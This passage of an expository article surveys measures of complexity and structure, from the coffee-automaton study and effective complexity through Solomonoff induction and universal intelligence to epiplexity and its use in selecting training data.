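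In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) tried a substitute they call apparent complexity, which is the compressed size of an image after blurring has averaged out its random detail. They applied it to a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. Entropy increases throughout the mixing, but the cup seems most complex partway through, when tendrils of cream extend into the coffee, so they wanted a measure that would rise and then fall.

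Aaronson and colleagues' "coffee automaton" is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In a second version, the cream particles move independently and can share a cell. To blur the grid, they replaced each cell with the average of the square around it and rounded the result to one of three levels: mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. They used the compressed size of the blurred grid as the complexity and the compressed size of the original grid as the entropy.

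In both versions, complexity rose and then fell while entropy grew. The peak complexity increased in proportion to the grid's side length, with a linear fit giving an r² of about 0.98 for the swapping version and 0.97 for the independent one. The maximum entropy increased with the grid's area.

However, the rounding introduced an error. Where the average is close to the boundary between two levels, tiny fluctuations cause neighbouring cells to be rounded to different levels, and the compressed file has to record the resulting ragged line. The line is as long as the grid is wide, so this error alone could make the peak grow in proportion to the grid's width.

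Aaronson and colleagues tried to correct for this by using seven levels and moving a cell to the most common level in its row if it was only one level away. The peak nearly vanished for independent particles but remained for swapping ones. The result for independent particles agreed with a proof in their appendix. If the squares are large enough, the average in each square is almost certainly close to its expected value, which a program can calculate from the grid size n and the number of steps t. The corrected image has a K of at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant. For a grid of side 100 after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant.

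The remaining peak was probably an error too. In an update to a blog post about *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson reported that the probability theorist Brent Werness had found a serious mistake within days of the paper's release. A 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that the swapping version never becomes complex either. Aaronson thought the correction had probably not removed all of the rounding error. Several compression programs had given similar curves, but they had all compressed the same kind of rounded image. He still defended the general method and suggested a different model, in which the tip of a cream tendril wanders randomly through the coffee and leaves a trail.

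Effective complexity itself would also stay low in the coffee automaton. After t steps, the grid is almost certainly a typical member of the set of states about as probable as it is, and a short program can describe that set using the rule, the starting state and t. Aaronson and colleagues make this argument about sophistication, which they call "irrelevant to the coffee cup or other physical systems" unless we limit the computing resources. If apparent complexity does peak in some other model of mixing, the peak will measure the detail left after blurring, which depends on how much the experimenter chooses to blur.

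Later simulations have produced a rise and fall with other measures. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) reports one for a gas spreading through a square box of side 100, using a measure based on symmetry and averaging over 100 simulation runs. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, models coffee and cream in one dimension. He averages the colours in 20 groups of cells, rounds them to 12 levels and counts the runs of equal values. The count starts at 2, rises to 12 and ends at 1. Because the averaged colours go steadily from light to dark, each level can form only one run, so the count cannot exceed the number of levels, and the peak of 12 depends on his choice of 12 levels.

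Ruijgrok also proposes a modified effective complexity for cases where a smooth curve f describes the regularities. The measure, V(f) = ¼(∫|f′(x)|^½ dx)², is based on how many flat steps are needed to approximate f to a given accuracy. He chose flat steps because human eyes are good at picking out edges. With sine waves, which suit hearing better, a sharp edge would count as complex. For the density of cream in the cup, V starts at zero, rises and returns to zero. V does not depend on the number of levels, but it measures the curve's shape rather than its algorithmic information content, which stays low because a short program can calculate the curve from the diffusion equation and the time.

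### Use in scientific theories

In *Complexity Measures* (1999), an online notebook he has kept updating, Shalizi objects to complexity measures in general. He complains that new ones appear every few months and that most are impossible to compute for anything of interest. He adds that they are "almost never related to any other variable", so they play no part in any theory of when or how things become complex. He would like a good measure to help answer questions such as whether humans are more complex than termites, or any organism more complex than a hurricane.

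The theorem connecting effective complexity with logical depth only partly answers this complaint, because nobody can compute logical depth in general either. Lloyd does not claim that one measure suits every purpose. In The Jim Rutt Show interview, he says that different fields have their own measures and advises people to use whichever works for them.

Shalizi makes an exception for statistical complexity, a measure he helped develop. It is the entropy of the states of an abstract machine that reproduces the statistics of the data. Lloyd describes it as closely related to effective complexity. Shalizi and two colleagues have calculated it for recordings from rat neurons.

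## What does it have to do with prediction and intelligence?

Effective complexity depends on which features count as regularities. In his 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann says that this is decided by a "complex adaptive system", his term for anything that learns or evolves from experience. Such a system takes in a stream of data about itself and the world and compresses the regularities it finds into a message, which he calls a schema. It then combines the schema with further data to predict events or guide its own behaviour, and the results determine which schemata survive.

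In biological evolution the schema is the genotype, in science it is a theory, and in a person's thinking it is an idea. The system need not be alive, since Gell-Mann included neural networks running on computers. A longer schema is not necessarily better. Gell-Mann (1996), in *Plectics*, says complexity may offer a selective advantage in many situations, but leaves it to evolutionary biologists to work out when.

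### Solomonoff induction

Gell-Mann's account does not specify how to get from compressed regularities to a prediction. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, had proposed an exact method in the 1960s. It uses every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) writes the total weight of a string x as

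P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits. This is the probability that the computer's output will begin with x if coin tosses supply the program. To predict the next bit, we compare the weight of x followed by a one with the weight of x followed by a zero. Suppose that only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that continues with a one and another of 14 bits that continues with a zero. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the probability of a one is 16/17, or about 94%.

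Effective complexity selects one ensemble and reports the length of its description, while Solomonoff's method keeps every hypothesis. The string x of 1,000 bits with 900 ones shows the difference. If we apply Solomonoff's weighting to ensembles, each ensemble E contributes 2^(−K(E)) × E(x), which is about 2^(−total information) when x is typical of E. The coin with 90% ones and the ensemble containing only x contribute about 2^(−499) each, and the fair coin contributes about 2^(−1,020). The coin with 99% ones, which effective complexity excludes because x fails its typicality test, contributes only about 2^(−707).

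Solomonoff's method adds up all of these contributions without a typicality test or a tolerance. It does not need to classify the positions of the zeros as pattern or noise, so it does not measure how much pattern the string contains.

### The cost of learning a law

Solomonoff also proved a limit on how much his method can err. Suppose that a computable random process μ generates the sequence. In one form of the method, the prediction is an average, ξ, over all computable processes, in which μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). Because μ is one term of the average and no term is negative,

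ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

A code based on ξ therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits for the sequence than a code based on μ itself, however long the sequence becomes. These extra bits limit the squared errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the inequality: the expected squared error, summed over all steps and over both possible values of the next bit, is at most ln 2 times the expected number of extra bits. The error in the probability of a zero always has the same size as the error in the probability of a one, so counting only one of them halves the limit:

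expected sum of (ξ's probability of a one − μ's probability of a one)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

The factor is about 0.35, so a law with a 30-bit description has a total squared error of at most about 10.4. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so an infinite sequence contains, on average, at most 1,040 such predictions.

The limit depends on the length of the law, not on the amount of noise. A biased coin and a strictly repeating pattern have the same limit if their descriptions are equally long. Noise makes the coin's tosses harder to predict, but it does so even for someone who already knows the bias. When there is no noise, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of wrong predictions at roughly K(μ).

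Like K(E), K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of a probabilistic law. But μ is the process that produced the data, and the effective complexity of the data can be much lower than K(μ). This happens for long outputs of a complicated stationary process when the tolerance grows with their length. The limit on the total error made while learning to predict the process still depends on K(μ).

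The guarantee is weaker when a law governs only part of a sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, where the second bit of each pair copies the first and the first bits may follow no law. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the predictable bits approach zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for some computable patterns, these errors still have an infinite sum. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but their upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that computes the pattern. Solomonoff's method can learn a pattern without separating it from noise, but it may take much longer when the pattern is mixed with bits that follow no law.

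### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) presents it, is

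Υ(π) = the sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. An environment is a computable probabilistic law for the agent's observations and rewards, given its actions so far. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and the formula gives more weight to simpler ones. Adding 10 bits to the length of an environment's description divides its weight by 1,024.

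Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI connects this definition with Solomonoff induction. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes AIXI as a combination of Solomonoff induction and the standard theory of rational choice. AIXI infers the environment with Solomonoff's method and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Effective complexity is connected to universal intelligence only through their formulas, which both use K to measure a probabilistic law. Effective complexity is a property of an object and universal intelligence of an agent, and a high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. The United States tax code is complex, but it does not act and so receives no reward. AIXI, which no computer could run, has a short definition and a very high universal intelligence score.

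Universal intelligence is also more sensitive to the choice of universal computer than K(x) is for long strings. If a change of computer alters K(μ) by 20 bits, the weight of environment μ changes by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of computer "highly nontrivial". Universal intelligence is a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to a real agent.

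### Epiplexity

These definitions ignore computing time, which matters in chess. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible line of play, but it would take far too long. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays at a superhuman level using a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is also short, so the network contains very little information by the measures discussed so far.

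Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that computation can create structure for an observer who lacks the time to run the shortest program. They call their measure of this structure epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". It applies to a random string X of n bits, which in practice is a whole dataset. The allowed models are programs that can do two things within a time limit T(n): draw a random string, and calculate the probability of any given string. Let P* be the model that minimises

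|P| + the expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

with ties going to the shortest program. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

The sum is close to total information, with a time limit added. Epiplexity uses the exact minimum of this sum, so there is no tolerance to choose. Like sophistication, it counts the bits needed for the actual data, so it needs no typicality test. Unlike effective complexity, which is defined for a single string, epiplexity is defined for a source of data.

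Finzi and colleagues mention effective complexity in one sentence, as a measure that, like sophistication, aims to separate random from structural content. They then object that such measures ignore the observer's limited computing time. The objection holds for the version that Ay and colleagues analysed, but Gell-Mann and Lloyd's 1996 formulation included a limit on computation time. In that respect, Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity, is closer to the original proposal than their brief mention suggests.

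They discuss sophistication at more length, and describe epiplexity as a generalisation of it to random sources and limited time. Adding a time limit to sophistication does not work. An interpreter that stops every program after a fixed time always halts, so the rule that models must halt no longer excludes it. It could then serve as the model for every string, and all strings would have the same small sophistication. Epiplexity seems to avoid this problem because a model must also calculate probabilities quickly, and for the interpreter that would mean adding up the weights of all the programs that might print a given string.

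### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. For a seed of k bits and an output of n bits, let ε(k) be the greatest advantage any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from n coin tosses. This advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of the output is at least n − 2 − nε(k) and its epiplexity is at most nε(k) plus a constant.

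The proof turns any model into a test, which a string passes if the model saves at least t bits on it. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most a fraction 2^(−t) of all n-bit strings pass. Because the test is fast, the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k). Adding these probabilities for every t from 1 to n gives an expected saving of only about 1 + nε(k) bits, so a longer model could never save enough to make up for its extra length.

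For example, if a good generator stretches 256 bits to a million, the output has an ordinary entropy of at most 256 bits but a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million. Its effective complexity is also low, because the set of all outputs has a short description. Both approaches therefore attribute little structure to the string, but they differ in how much randomness they attribute to it.

It is harder to prove that epiplexity is ever high. Finzi and colleagues show that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. They acknowledge that this is a very modest amount of structure.

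### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. Listing its parameters would greatly overstate the number. Their simpler method, prequential coding, encodes each piece of training data using the network's current prediction, then trains the network on that piece. Someone with the same untrained network could decode the data, repeat the training and get the same trained network. The estimate for the network alone is the total length of this code minus the number of bits it would take to encode the same data using the trained network.

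The estimate is the area between the network's loss curve and the curve's final level, where loss is the number of bits the network needs per token (a small unit of data). If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The area is small for random data, because the curve stays flat, and for very simple data, because the curve drops at once.

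The subtraction is not rigorous, because both quantities are upper limits. A second method, requential coding, trains a student network on data sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who has the student. Requential coding gives an explicit description with a known running time, but is typically 2 to 10 times slower. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

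### What the experiments found

Some of the experiments use elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under rule 15, which gives a periodic pattern, the networks learned quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any of them, and an observer with unlimited time would find almost no difference in structure between the three.

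More computing time can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others did so in 16 stages. With little computing time, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the patterns that move along the row and collide. With enough computing time, the staged networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the staged networks had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

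The order of the data also affects entropy and epiplexity. They trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first order gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks trained on either order solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first network was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

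Comparing 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, they found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the images, where over 99% of the information was random. For larger datasets they derive a formula from scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data. With unlimited computing time, the epiplexity of D tokens approaches

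(β / (1−β)) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for text, or 11 gigabytes, and about 5 billion bits for images of 32 by 32 pixels. These figures come from the less rigorous prequential method.

### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with high epiplexity may teach a network structures that it can reuse on unfamiliar tasks. They caution that these structures may be irrelevant to a particular task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues test the idea, which they call "largely untested", in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). Two of them also worked on Finzi and colleagues' paper.

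They trained separate networks on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. This is weak evidence because there are only five data points. They then built EpiSelect, a method that chooses training data to increase epiplexity. They compared it with ADO, an earlier method that favours data on which the loss is falling quickly. The scores are average accuracies on ten tasks.

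| Parameters | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller network's lead over ADO is within the variation between training runs, and the larger network's lead is half a percentage point. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity. Training a network on its output raised the network's score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from an untuned generator already raised it to 76.0. They acknowledge that they used small networks and maximised a stand-in for epiplexity.

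Other papers use epiplexity differently. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies it to language models that set problems for themselves, and reports that the learnable information in the problems rises and then falls as the model solving them gets larger. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a model may learn a great deal from simulated market data, but that the data's epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to Gell-Mann's schemata, because it uses "epiplexity" for the amount of environmental structure that an agent's internal state encodes.
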